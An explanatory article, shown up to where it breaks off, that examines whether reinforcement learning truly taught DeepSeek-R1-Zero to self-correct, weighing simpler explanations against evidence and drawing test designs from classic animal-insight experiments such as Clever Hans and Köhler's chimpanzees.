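# Ruling Out Simpler Explanations Before Crediting Reinforcement Learning With New Cognitive Behaviors

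## What reinforcement learning is said to have taught language models

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. AI companies use the method to make large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, better at mathematics and programming. Models trained this way tend to write long answers, and they sometimes stop partway through, write "wait", and go over a step again. Developers have called this self-correction or reflection and credited reinforcement learning with teaching it.

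The best-known claim of this kind concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek announced in January 2025. In the accompanying report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues wrote that reflection had arisen in the model "spontaneously", with no human demonstrations of it to copy. A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in *Nature* that September. Judging the claim requires knowing what the model was like before reinforcement learning and how the training changed it.

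### How a language model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the question and everything it has written so far. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as repeating until the model produces an end marker or reaches its token limit.

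A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer on each try. The model also cannot delete what it has written. If it makes a mistake in its third line, the mistake stays in the text that shapes every later token, and the model can only correct it by writing more. A word like "wait" could therefore help by making a correction likely to follow, or it could be a mannerism with no such effect.

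The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and becomes a base model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was built from a base model called DeepSeek-V3-Base, which, according to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A base model continues text, so it may answer an exam question, or it may add another one, as a worksheet would. Developers therefore wrap the question in a prompt template, a fixed piece of wording that makes an answer the natural continuation. DeepSeek's template described a conversation in which an assistant first thinks about the problem and then answers, with tags around each part. The researchers left out any request to reflect or to use a particular strategy because they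 wanted to see what the training alone would produce.

Most developers do not go straight from a base model to reinforcement learning. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, describes the conventional order: pretraining, then fine-tuning on good answers that people have written, then adjustment to human preferences. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the demonstrations and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, a procedure now called zero RL. (The better-known DeepSeek-R1 is a different model. DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on thousands of worked examples, so it says much less about what reinforcement learning does unaided.)

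### The loop of sampling, checking and updating

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). "Verifiable" means a program can decide whether an answer is right, either by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running submitted code against test cases. No person or second language model grades the reasoning.

The training loop starts with the model writing a group of separate answers to one question. In a related experiment on a smaller model, DeepSeek used 16 per question. A program then checks each final answer. For R1-Zero, it also checked that the reasoning was between the proper tags, which earned a format reward. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and the difference determines the answer's advantage. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, those 4 have a positive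 advantage and the other 12 have a negative one, so GRPO changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. The loop repeats with new questions for thousands of steps.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the *Nature* paper, pointed out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that this loop has no learning signal if every answer in the group is wrong, so the base model has to be a decent guesser to begin with. By the same reasoning, the loop can reward a phrase such as "wait, let me check" only when a sampled answer happens to contain it.

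Kambhampati also pointed out that the reward goes to the whole answer, so training reinforces every token in a correct answer, including dead ends. If a model writes "wait", takes an unhelpful detour and still gets the right result, the update reinforces the detour too. He thought it strange to train on outcomes alone and then conclude that the model had learned something about the process. That goes a little far, since habits that help should appear more often in correct answers and so be reinforced more over thousands of steps. But this doesn't guarantee that every habit strengthened by training is one that helped.

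### What DeepSeek reported

The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the January report and to 77.9% in the *Nature* version. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over the same training. *DeepSeek-R1* called this growth "thinking time" and described it as "an intrinsic development within the model".

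Three people drew up a list of ten reflective words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". According to the supplement, the count of these words rose five- to seven-fold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

The five- to seven-fold increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is a raw count and the answers were getting much longer at the same time. A model that wrote in the same style at six times the length would produce about six times as many of these words. The list also includes "but" and "however", which appear in plenty of prose that involves no reflection. Length explains much less of the late spikes in "wait", which are better evidence that something in the model's style changed.

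The term "aha moment" comes from an intermediate version of the model's attempt to solve an equation with one square root nested inside another. The model squared both sides, rearranged, squared again, and reached a fourth-degree polynomial. Then it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and wrote that it would reevaluate the problem step by step. DeepSeek's researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned to give a problem more thought by reconsidering its first approach, and they called it an aha moment for themselves too.

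In the printed excerpt, the model returns to the same algebra after the announcement. It squares both sides, isolates the inner root, and proposes to square again. The excerpt ends before any answer, so a reader cannot tell whether the model had made an error or whether it found one when it paused.

The wording became somewhat more careful between January and September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the team had reduced its anthropomorphizing in response to the referees. In the *Nature* version, Guo and colleagues identify the aha moment with a sudden increase in the word "wait", which can be counted, and write that reflection "seemed to emerge organically". They also conclude that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. But they write that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving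 strategies" once it has the right incentives.

### Four claims that travel together

That account contains four claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them:

1. After the training, the model re-checks its work or changes its approach.
2. Before the training, it did this less often or never.
3. Doing this makes its answers better.
4. The reward for correct answers is what caused the behavior.

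In an invented example, someone asks a trained model how many packs of six pencils a teacher must buy to get 48. It replies: "48 divided by 6 is 8. Wait, let me check that. 6 times 8 is 48. The answer is 8." The trained model clearly writes out a check. But if the saved copy from before the training writes the check equally often when both versions answer a hundred such questions, the behavior is not new. If the trained model gets just as many questions right when it is prevented from writing the check, the check does not help. And if a second copy, trained for just as long with no reward for being correct, writes the check as often as the first, the reward for correct answers did not produce it. More likely, the check came from homework-help pages in the pretraining data.

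R1-Zero's transcripts establish that the behavior occurs, and the word counts support the view that it became more common. However, Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that it already produced some reflective passages before any reinforcement learning.

It is harder to say whether reflection improved the answers. Accuracy and the use of reflective words rose during the same run, but training changed other things at the same time, and other experiments show that the two don't always rise together. DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models produced longer, repetitive answers with no meaningful gain on AIME. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the reflective word "wait" through the training of many openly available models. The opposite happened with one of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was trained with zero RL from a base model that did not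 use the word. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, yet "wait" occurred only four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens of its answers.

The natural way to test what causes the increase in reflection is to repeat the training with only the reward changed and see whether the increase still occurs. The R1-Zero curves do not provide this test, because that model's reward depended on correctness throughout training.

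### The rival explanations

Several simpler accounts could produce the same transcripts and the same rising curves:

- Inheritance from earlier data: the model picked up reflective writing from its pretraining text, and reinforcement learning at most made it more frequent.
- A handicapped baseline: the "before" measurement understated the base model, for instance because the prompt template did not suit it, so that ordinary recovery looks like new ability.
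- Objective bias: the way the algorithm computes its updates favors longer answers regardless of what earns reward, as Liu and colleagues argue of GRPO.
- Mere exposure to training: further rounds of training on the model's own answers would bring out the behavior even if the rewards carried no information about correctness.
- Imitation of the form of reflection: the model has learned the phrases that accompany re-checking in human writing, and produces them whether or not any re-checking takes place.

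These explanations can be true together, and some already have some published evidence behind them. Kou and colleagues note that the 10.8% starting score of Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model was low under the template they used, which makes the baseline suspect. It is also easy to find base models imitating the form of reflection. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025), an earlier pilot study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, shows a base model reaching the correct value, 12, and then changing it to 4 while "reflecting".

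Inheritance is the explanation that DeepSeek addressed most directly. The company acknowledges in the supplement that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it did not add them on purpose. It also says that the base model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces, which are written-out solutions with their intermediate steps. As a control, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B. That model was released in August 2024, one month before OpenAI launched o1, the first of the long-reasoning models, so its training data could not have included text generated by such models. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen2-Math-7B's makers had tuned to follow instructions.

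This is a sensible control, and it makes it hard to argue that the accuracy gains depend on copying o1. DeepSeek went further and concluded that the model had developed advanced reasoning strategies by itself. The scores alone don't support that conclusion, because they measure how many problems the model got right, not how it solved them or how often it reconsidered a step. People also wrote phrases like "let me check that" on the internet before o1 existed, so the model could have learned them from human text.

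### Why the attribution matters

Two models can produce identical transcripts for different reasons, and those reasons matter for predicting what the next model will do. If rewarding correct answers creates reflection, developers should expect it wherever they apply enough reinforcement learning, even to base models that show no trace of it. If reflection comes from earlier training data, whether it appears depends on the choice of data, and more reinforcement learning on a different base model may raise its scores without changing its style.

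People who monitor models have a more immediate stake, because some safety methods depend on reading the working that many reasoning models write out before they answer. Kou and colleagues point out that certain techniques for estimating a model's uncertainty count words such as "wait" as signs of doubt. These techniques work only if such words track doubt. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B got about 9% of the MATH-500 problems wrong, but that measure would have rated it as confident on nearly every problem.

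## How animal psychologists tested apparent insight

Animal psychologists have faced this attribution problem for more than a century. When an animal does something that looks like reasoning, several causes could have produced the behavior, and watching more closely does not settle which one did. The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, held that a researcher has to determine what the animal would have done if its circumstances had differed in specific ways. Much of the skill in the classic experiments on insight lay in choosing which circumstance to change.

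### Clever Hans

Hans, a horse in Berlin, became famous around 1904 for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He appeared to read, add, keep track of the calendar and recognize musical notes. His owner, von Osten, had taught him with a children's counting device and believed Hans understood. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the tests that showed he did not.

Pfungst began by varying what the questioner knew. The experimenters showed Hans cards with numbers that no person present could see and asked him to tap each number. He got 8% of these 49 tests right, and 98% of another 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number. For arithmetic, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans tapped it correctly in 3 of 31 tests. When the men repeated the tests knowing the answers, he was right in 29 of 31.

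Hans could not read or add, but he was getting the answers from somewhere. Von Osten thought the horse's hearing was so keen that he could pick up a question a person spoke only inwardly. In von Osten's own tests, Hans got 19 of 20 questions wrong when the sound was blocked and all 28 right when it was not. But when Pfungst repeated these tests, Hans kept answering correctly with the sound supposedly blocked. He did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question at all, even in his head. Pfungst concluded that von Osten's expectations had produced his results.

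Pfungst then tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. He put large blinders on the horse and had the questioner stand where Hans could hear him but not see him, then step forward into view and ask again. Hans answered 6% of the questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% when he could. He wore the blinders both times, so discomfort from them could not explain the failures.

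In 11 of the 102 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner, and he counted these separately. This precaution mattered more in an earlier series with smaller blinders, where 39 of 108 tests were doubtful and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten had counted such cases as tests without sight. Doing the same in that series would have raised Hans's score on tests supposedly without sight from 24% to about 53%, and made it look as if he could manage without visual signs.

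The signal was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking the question, the questioner unintentionally leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Hans had learned the fairly difficult skill of watching people for these movements.

### Köhler's chimpanzees

Signals from a person are much less likely to explain what the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler saw in January 1914. He had shut six young chimpanzees in a room with smooth walls, nailed a banana to the roof in one corner, and gone outside to watch through a grating. A wooden box stood about two and a half metres from the fruit. According to Köhler's *The Mentality of Apes* (1925), all six animals jumped for the banana and missed. One, Sultan, soon gave up and paced about. Then he stopped in front of the box, seized it, tipped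 it over towards the banana, climbed on, leapt, and tore the fruit down. About five minutes had passed since Köhler put up the banana, but only a few seconds passed between Sultan's pause at the box and his first bite.

Many psychologists of the time explained animal problem solving by chance. On their theory, an animal makes various unconnected movements, some sequence of them happens to succeed, and the success makes the animal likely to repeat that sequence. Köhler replied that a solution found this way should look like a series of fragments that start, stop and go off in different directions. He described Sultan instead as pausing, often to look the scene over, then starting abruptly and reaching the goal in one smooth run. His criterion of insight was that the animal should produce the whole solution at once, "with reference to the whole lay-out of the field", which meant acting from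 the outset on how the fruit, the box and the space between them were related.

DeepSeek's excerpt from R1-Zero has two of these marks, the pause and the sudden change of tone, although it breaks off before any solution.

A younger chimpanzee, Koko, gave a messier result. Köhler gave him a small box as a toy, and Koko pushed it about and sat on it. An hour later, Köhler chained him near a wall with fruit hanging on it and the box a few metres away. Koko jumped, tried to lasso the fruit with his rope, and gave the box a few hesitant pushes. After Köhler added a piece of orange to make the bait more attractive, Koko dragged the box at least three metres, climbed up and took the fruit, about a quarter of an hour after the test began. A few minutes later, with the fruit in a new place, he dragged the box most of the way, stopped a quarter of a metre short, and knocked it around in a rage. He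 did not solve the problem again until nineteen days after his first success, but from then on he solved it reliably.

Koko's sudden success therefore did not mean that he had learned something he could use again minutes later. Earlier play may also have helped him. Shortly before he first pushed a box under some fruit and climbed on it, he had been pushing a box around as a toy and sitting on it. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, point out that little is known about what Köhler's chimpanzees had done with boxes before, or how much this helped them.

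Köhler also acknowledged that practice might make a procedure that began as an accident smoother and more like a genuine solution, so smoothness is most informative on an animal's first attempt. R1-Zero had been through more than 8,000 training steps by the time it was writing "wait" frequently.

### Eleven pigeons with known histories

Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, avoided the problem of unknown experience by repeating Köhler's test with pigeons, which normally neither push objects towards targets nor climb on them to reach things. If a pigeon did either, the researchers would know where it had learned the behavior.

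The full training had three parts. The birds learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which the researchers placed at random points along the base of the chamber wall. When the spot was absent, the researchers withheld food for pushing until the birds stopped doing it, which psychologists call extinction. The banana was never in the chamber during push training, and three of the birds took eight, one and four weeks to become good at pushing. In separate sessions, with the box fixed to the floor, the birds learned to climb onto it and peck a toy banana overhead. Finally, each bird spent time alone with the banana out of reach until it no longer jumped or flew at it.

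For the test, the researchers hung the banana 41 centimetres above the floor near the edge of the chamber and put the box somewhere else. There was no green spot. Some birds had received all three parts of the training and others had not:

| What the birds had learned | Birds | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards the spot, climbing and pecking, and not jumping or flying at the banana | 4 | All four solved the problem, three of them in under two minutes and one after 24 minutes |
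| Pushing towards the spot, and climbing and pecking, but with no extinction of jumping and flying | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved the problem after about 7 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, and pushing the box with no target | 2 | Both pushed the box around aimlessly; after more than 14 minutes one stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked |
| Climbing and pecking, but not pushing | 2 | Neither pushed the box |
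| Pecking the banana, but not climbing | 2 | Both stretched towards the banana and gave up, although the box was already underneath it |

(The "under two minutes" comes from Cook and Fowler's account. The bird that needed 24 minutes had 1,000 watts of film lighting on it for the first 20, and solved the problem within four minutes of the researchers turning the lights down.)

The three quick birds behaved much like Sultan. Each stretched and turned beneath the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, the bird began pushing the box towards the banana, correcting its course as it went. It stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked the banana. People who watched the tapes credited the pigeons with many human thoughts and feelings. Epstein and colleagues noted that these solutions were insightful by Köhler's criteria.

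They also offered an explanation that didn't require insight. At first the banana and the box prompted competing behaviors, which looked like puzzlement. The bird soon stopped reaching for the banana, because earlier attempts had never succeeded, and was left facing the box, which it had learned to push. Once the box was under the banana, the bird saw the arrangement in which it had learned to climb and peck. Each action set up the conditions for the next, so the bird didn't need to plan the whole sequence.

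The birds had only ever earned food for pushing the box towards a green spot, and Epstein and colleagues said it was still unclear why they pushed it towards the banana. One clue came from birds that had learned to push towards the spot but had not learned to peck the banana. These birds did not push the box towards the banana until the researchers taught them to peck it. Learning that the banana mattered was apparently enough to make them push towards it.

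Even with this explanation, the researchers called the performances "genuinely novel". They had never rewarded a bird for pushing the box towards the banana, or for pushing it at all while the banana was present, and had deliberately extinguished pushing in those conditions. Pushing, climbing and pecking each had a traceable history, but the combination was new.

The same distinction is easy to miss in arguments about language models. If "let me check that" appeared often in a model's pretraining data, the phrase would not be new to the model. The model could still have learned during reinforcement learning when the phrase is useful, but a researcher would need separate evidence to show this.

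Epstein's comparisons use one or two birds for most training histories, and the test sessions differed in length. The researchers stopped testing the two non-climbers after ten minutes, but one of the aimless pushers needed more than fourteen to reach the banana. The contrast between directed and aimless pushing is more convincing because it appears in how the birds moved the box as well as in whether they succeeded.

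Cook and Fowler later found support for it by accident, when an apparently minor detail of the training decided whether the "insight" appeared. They trained two pigeons with a black dot in place of the green spot, and the first one they tested pushed the box all over the arena for 20 minutes without solving the problem. They reread the 1984 paper and realized that they had not extinguished pushing when the dot was absent. They added this step, along with a two-second delay before the reward so that the bird would learn to stop at the dot. After six more sessions, the pigeon solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box nearer to the banana. The other pigeon had the improved training before its first test and solved the problem in 166 seconds.

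### Whether the pigeons knew what the box was for

The successful pigeons might still have understood that a box is something to stand on, an understanding psychologists call a grasp of means and ends. A bird with that understanding and a bird following a chain of habits would both push a single box to the banana, so Cook and Fowler added a second box.

Both boxes were blue and the same size. One had a flat top. The other had a funnel sticking up from the middle and blunt metal prongs along the sides, so a pigeon could not comfortably stand on it. The two birds in this experiment learned to push both boxes to the dot, were rewarded equally for each, and practiced standing on other boxes. In the test, both blue boxes were the same distance from the banana. A bird that understood what the box was for should push only the flat one, while a bird acting on its history of rewards should push both.

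One of the pigeons, which had already solved the single-box problem, failed two tests with two boxes, each lasting about ten minutes. In the first, it moved the useless spiked box 138 centimetres and the useful flat one 108. The other pigeon reached the banana in all three of its two-box tests, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds, but it also pushed both boxes around, often away from the banana. With only the flat box in the arena, it reached the banana in 24 seconds. To check that this pigeon could tell the boxes apart, Cook and Fowler then rewarded it for moving only the spiked one, which it learned to do within a session.

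In its first test, the successful pigeon concentrated on the flat box after brief contact with the spiked one. By the criteria Cook and Fowler had set beforehand, this would have counted as evidence of means-end understanding. But in the second test, the bird spent most of the first two minutes pushing the spiked box. A report of the first test alone would have seemed to show a pigeon choosing the right tool.

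Cook and Fowler concluded that their pigeons had probably chained together learned behaviors and did not understand what the boxes were for. With only two birds, the evidence is suggestive at best. The birds had also never practiced standing on the flat blue box, and the researchers acknowledged that such practice might have changed the outcome. They also mention that seeing two rewarded objects at once may have drawn the birds' attention away from the banana. Still, the two explanations predict different mistakes in this experiment, so it can help distinguish them in a way that no number of single-box successes could.

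### Crows and string

Some crows and parrots can pull up food on a long string at their first attempt. The bird pulls with its beak, steps on the slack to hold it, and repeats. One explanation is insight, meaning the bird imagines what pulling and stepping will do before acting. The alternative is a feedback loop, in which the bird sees the food come nearer and stay nearer after a pull and a step, and that sight acts as a reward that keeps it going.

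In *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010) tried to separate the two by limiting what the birds could see. They caught 12 wild New Caledonian crows, a species known for making tools, and divided them into three groups of four. One group began with meat on an ordinary hanging string, and three of its four birds got the meat on their first trial. The researchers then ran the string through a three-centimetre hole in a sheet of plywood. A crow could now see the meat only from directly above the hole, where it is hard to judge whether something is coming closer.

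Taylor and colleagues reasoned that this should have made little difference if the crows were working from an imagined plan. But the experienced birds made ten times as many errors as before. The share of pulls they followed with a step fell from 96.5% on the ordinary string to 55.7%. They went wrong in 63% of their attempts when they had not looked down the hole first, compared with 9% when they had. All four birds got worse, but with so few birds the researchers' statistical test cannot return a p-value below 0.0625, so even a perfectly consistent result misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

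Four other crows had no experience of string pulling when they encountered the plywood. One solved the problem on its fifth trial and improved gradually after that. The other three never solved it, including one that pulled the string 188 times without stepping on it. The last four crows were equally inexperienced but had a mirror beside the apparatus that gave them a side view of the meat. Two of them solved the problem about as efficiently as the experienced group.

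The mirror is a clever addition because it restores the missing feedback while leaving the plywood in place. However, the mirror results are weak evidence, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledged. One of the two successful birds never obviously looked in the mirror during its successful trials, and the other had its back to the mirror in two of its six successes. The mirror group had also had 20 practice trials finding food with a mirror. More generally, a drop in performance without visual feedback doesn't rule out understanding, because a person who understands string would probably also fumble if they couldn't see what they were pulling.

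A later experiment avoided that objection by looking at which string the birds chose. In *An end to insight?*, Taylor, Knaebe and Gray gave crows and humans a version of the task on a horizontal surface. The Royal Society's *Crows do not plan their clever tricks* (2012) describes two strings with meat at the far end of each, one of which had a visible 10-centimetre gap. Anyone who thought ahead about the effect of pulling would choose the unbroken string. The humans succeeded, but none of the crows showed a significant preference, and only one ever got the meat. Milius, writing in Science News, adds that the string lay in S-shaped loops, so the first pulls took up slack without moving the meat. One bird kept pulling anyway, but it was as willing to pull an unconnected string as a connected one.

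Taylor, Knaebe and Gray concluded that their results "clearly show" that perceptual feedback, and not insight, produces string pulling in these crows. The evidence against insight is fairly good, but the evidence for feedback is weaker, and later work has complicated it. In *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task*, Bastos, Wood and Taylor (2021) gave the broken-string choice to kea, a New Zealand parrot skilled at pulling up hanging string. None of the seven birds did better than chance over 20 trials. The birds then practiced with hanging strings, where they could watch the reward rise, but they still chose at random when retested, so experience of feedback did not enable them to solve the task.

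*On the origins of physical cognition in corvids* (Jacobs, 2017) reports an experiment with apes, peafowl and several members of the crow family in which the first pulls again did not bring the food closer. Most of the animals still pulled the string all the way in, so they did not need to see progress to continue. But the birds from the crow family seemed to choose between strings at random, much as Taylor's birds had. Persistence and choice therefore seem to have different causes, which an experiment that measured only whether the animals got the food would have missed.

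Gruber et al. found that New Caledonian crows could plan three behaviors ahead on problems where they had to use one tool to get another, with each stage out of sight of the others. The broken-string result therefore applies to string pulling and does not show that the species cannot plan.

### Four designs for testing a language model

These experiments supply four ways of testing whether a language model has learned to correct itself: removing a cue, varying the learning history, removing the feedback, and changing the task so that rival explanations predict different errors. Each is aimed at particular rivals, so passing one leaves the others standing. (Whether the simpler explanation should win by default in the meantime, as the rule known as Morgan's canon is often taken to imply, is a separate matter.)

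The equivalent of a cue is anything in the test that could produce the behavior without the ability. For instance, a prompt template might resemble text in which people write out how they check their work. Or the test problem might have appeared in the pretraining data, so the model could reach the right answer even if it reasoned badly.

The comparison is loosest for feedback, because the crows lost sight of the meat in the middle of a task, whereas R1-Zero received its reward only after finishing an answer. The nearest equivalent is to repeat the training with a reward unrelated to correctness.

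A researcher can vary the errors more easily, for example by giving the model two half-finished solutions to the pencil problem, one stating that 48 divided by 6 is 7 and the other that it is 8. A model that checks its work should revise the 7 and keep the 8, while one that has only picked up the phrases might write "wait" equally often after both and sometimes change the 8.

| Design | In animals | On a trained language model | Result that favors a simpler explanation |
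|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | Hans cannot see the questioner, or the questioner does not know the answer | Compare the model before and after training under several prompt templates, using problems that it cannot have seen | The difference shrinks or disappears when the template or the problems change |
| Vary the learning history | Pigeons learn different combinations of pushing, climbing and pecking | Apply the same reinforcement learning to base models with and without reflective writing in their earlier data | Reflection increases only in models that had already learned to write it |
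| Remove the feedback | Crows cannot easily see whether the meat is getting closer | Repeat the training with rewards that carry no information about correctness | Reflection increases just as much |
| Make rival explanations predict different errors | Pigeons choose between two boxes, and crows between a whole and a broken string | Insert a mistake into one half-finished solution and leave another correct | The model "reconsiders" both equally often |

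In some respects, language models are far easier to test than animals. Epstein could not give one pigeon two different training histories, so most comparisons between histories also compared different birds. A researcher can copy a base model, train the copies differently and know that they started out identical. Testing also changes an animal. Cook and Fowler's second pigeon had already had three unrewarded tests before its last two-box test, which may explain some of its speed. A saved model's parameters stay the same from one question to the next unless someone trains it in between. Researchers can also test every saved checkpoint to see when a habit appeared, but nobody could return Sultan to the state he was in before he noticed the box.

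Repeating a large training run is expensive, however, and two runs from the same starting point can diverge by chance. Comparing only one pair of copies may therefore be misleading, much like comparing only one pair of pigeons.

The greater difficulty is that researchers often don't know what a model learned before reinforcement learning. Epstein's design worked because pigeons start with almost no relevant habits and the experimenter teaches them one at a time. A base model has already learned from trillions of tokens, often from sources that its developer has not disclosed in detail. Outsiders know roughly what DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on, but they cannot search the text for examples of people catching their own mistakes. Anyone studying R1-Zero is therefore closer to Köhler's position than to Epstein's. They can observe and test the model as often as they like, but they have no record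 of much of the earlier experience that might explain its behavior.

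## What the model could already do before the training

Anyone with enough hardware can run DeepSeek-V3-Base and see what it writes, even without access to its training text. If the base model already reflects on its work, reinforcement learning did not introduce that behavior. If it can already solve the problems that the trained model solves, the training may have added little besides reliability. The results of both comparisons depend on how researchers word the question, how many answers they sample and what they count as a success.

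### Reflection at step zero

A few weeks after DeepSeek announced R1-Zero, Liu and colleagues published a pilot study of base models that had received no reinforcement learning. They gave six models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each model answered every question eight times at each of ten temperatures (the temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens), producing 40,000 answers per model. The researchers then searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again", but not "wait", because it can appear in a base model's ramblings without any re-checking. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B used at least one of the phrases.

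The pilot did not include DeepSeek-V3-Base, so in March 2025 Liu and colleagues hosted that model and gave it 500 MATH questions in DeepSeek's own template. They also made their count stricter by combining a list of 15 phrases with an LLM judge (a language model that labels another model's output), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each method makes mistakes that the other can catch. The phrase list wrongly flagged an answer that said to increase a number "and check again", which was just a step in a search. The judge wrongly flagged an answer that tried 496, saw that it was not a multiple of 3, and moved on to 492.

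DeepSeek-V3-Base produced what the researchers called "a decent amount" of self-reflection. In one answer, it wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." So some of R1-Zero's reflective style was already present before reinforcement learning.

It is less clear how common the style was before the training. The combined count includes every question for which at least one of eight answers contains reflection, which makes rare reflection look common. If a model reflects in 5% of its answers, about 34% of questions will have at least one reflective answer among eight. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports spontaneous reflection in only about 0.6% of cases when a pretrained model worked on MATH-500. The results also depend on which phrases are counted as reflection. The pilot found none in Llama-3.1-8B, but a month later Liu and colleagues, using a different list, reported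 that Llama models frequently wrote "think again".

Base models' reflection is also often useless. In answers from Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the pilot study found four kinds of reflection: confirming a right answer, correcting a wrong one, changing a right one to a wrong one, and going over the problem repeatedly without reaching an answer. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases occurred in wrong answers. Hard problems probably produce both more errors and more reflection, so this doesn't show that the reflection did harm.

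R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflective answers were not reliably better either. Liu and colleagues took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers that contained reflection with those that did not. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This comparison has a similar weakness, because a model might reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly.

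In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's reward and number of retries rose together after step 88, and the researchers described the training as turning superficial reflection into effective reflection. That would be a real change in what the model can do, even if it already used every phrase involved before training.

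### Reflection in half-trained models

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, looked even earlier, at 40 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-2, an openly released family of models with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each checkpoint a problem and a worked solution that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. The wrong solution was either the model's own or one in which the researchers had planted errors.

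Six sets of problems and 40 checkpoints gave 240 combinations. The models recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of them and from at least one of their own errors in 154. One success is a lenient threshold, since the planted-error version of GSM8K (a set of grade-school math problems) alone has 9,070 items. The 154 combinations with at least one self-correction are about 64.2% of the 240. The paper describes this figure as the share of "task attempts" in which the models showed some ability to self-correct, but the success rate per attempt could be far lower.

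When the errors were planted, accuracy rose fairly steadily over pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of computing power. When the errors were the models' own, their tendency to write about mistakes grew much more consistently than their ability to fix them. On GSM8K, the correlation was 0.75 for how often a model wrote that something was wrong and only 0.26 for how often it reached the right answer. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the two figures were 0.73 and 0.09. The correlations for right answers were low partly because these tests used only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed, so they were hard.

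Adding "Wait," is the kind of cue Pfungst looked for with Hans, because it signals when the model should reconsider. Essential AI's researchers tested its effect using a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. Without the cue, later checkpoints still recovered from planted errors more often than earlier ones, though usually with no mention of an error in the output. Adding "Wait, I made a mistake" raised accuracy a great deal, and plain "Wait," raised it less. When the output after plain "Wait," acknowledged an error, accuracy was about as high as with the longer cue.

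The experiment resembles the pencil test in the previous section, except that every solution the models saw was wrong, so the results can't show how often a model would have "corrected" a right one. They show that a model can recover from some errors long before any reinforcement learning, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop to look for errors unprompted.

### How the wording changes the baseline

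A base model can also score badly because the prompt template does not suit it. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks, presenting the questions in four ways. They also trained the same model with reinforcement learning, which brought its average to 51.4%. The apparent benefit of that training depends on which "before" score one subtracts:

| How the base model saw the question | Base average (%) | Apparent gain from training (points) |
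|---|---|---|
| The question alone, with no template | 38.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen's template, which asks for step-by-step reasoning | 26.5 | 24.9 |
| After four solved examples | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek's R1 template | 0.0 | 51.4 |

(The paper prints the base model's AIME score without a template as 0.2. The average of 38.2 only works if the score was 20.0, or six problems out of 30.)

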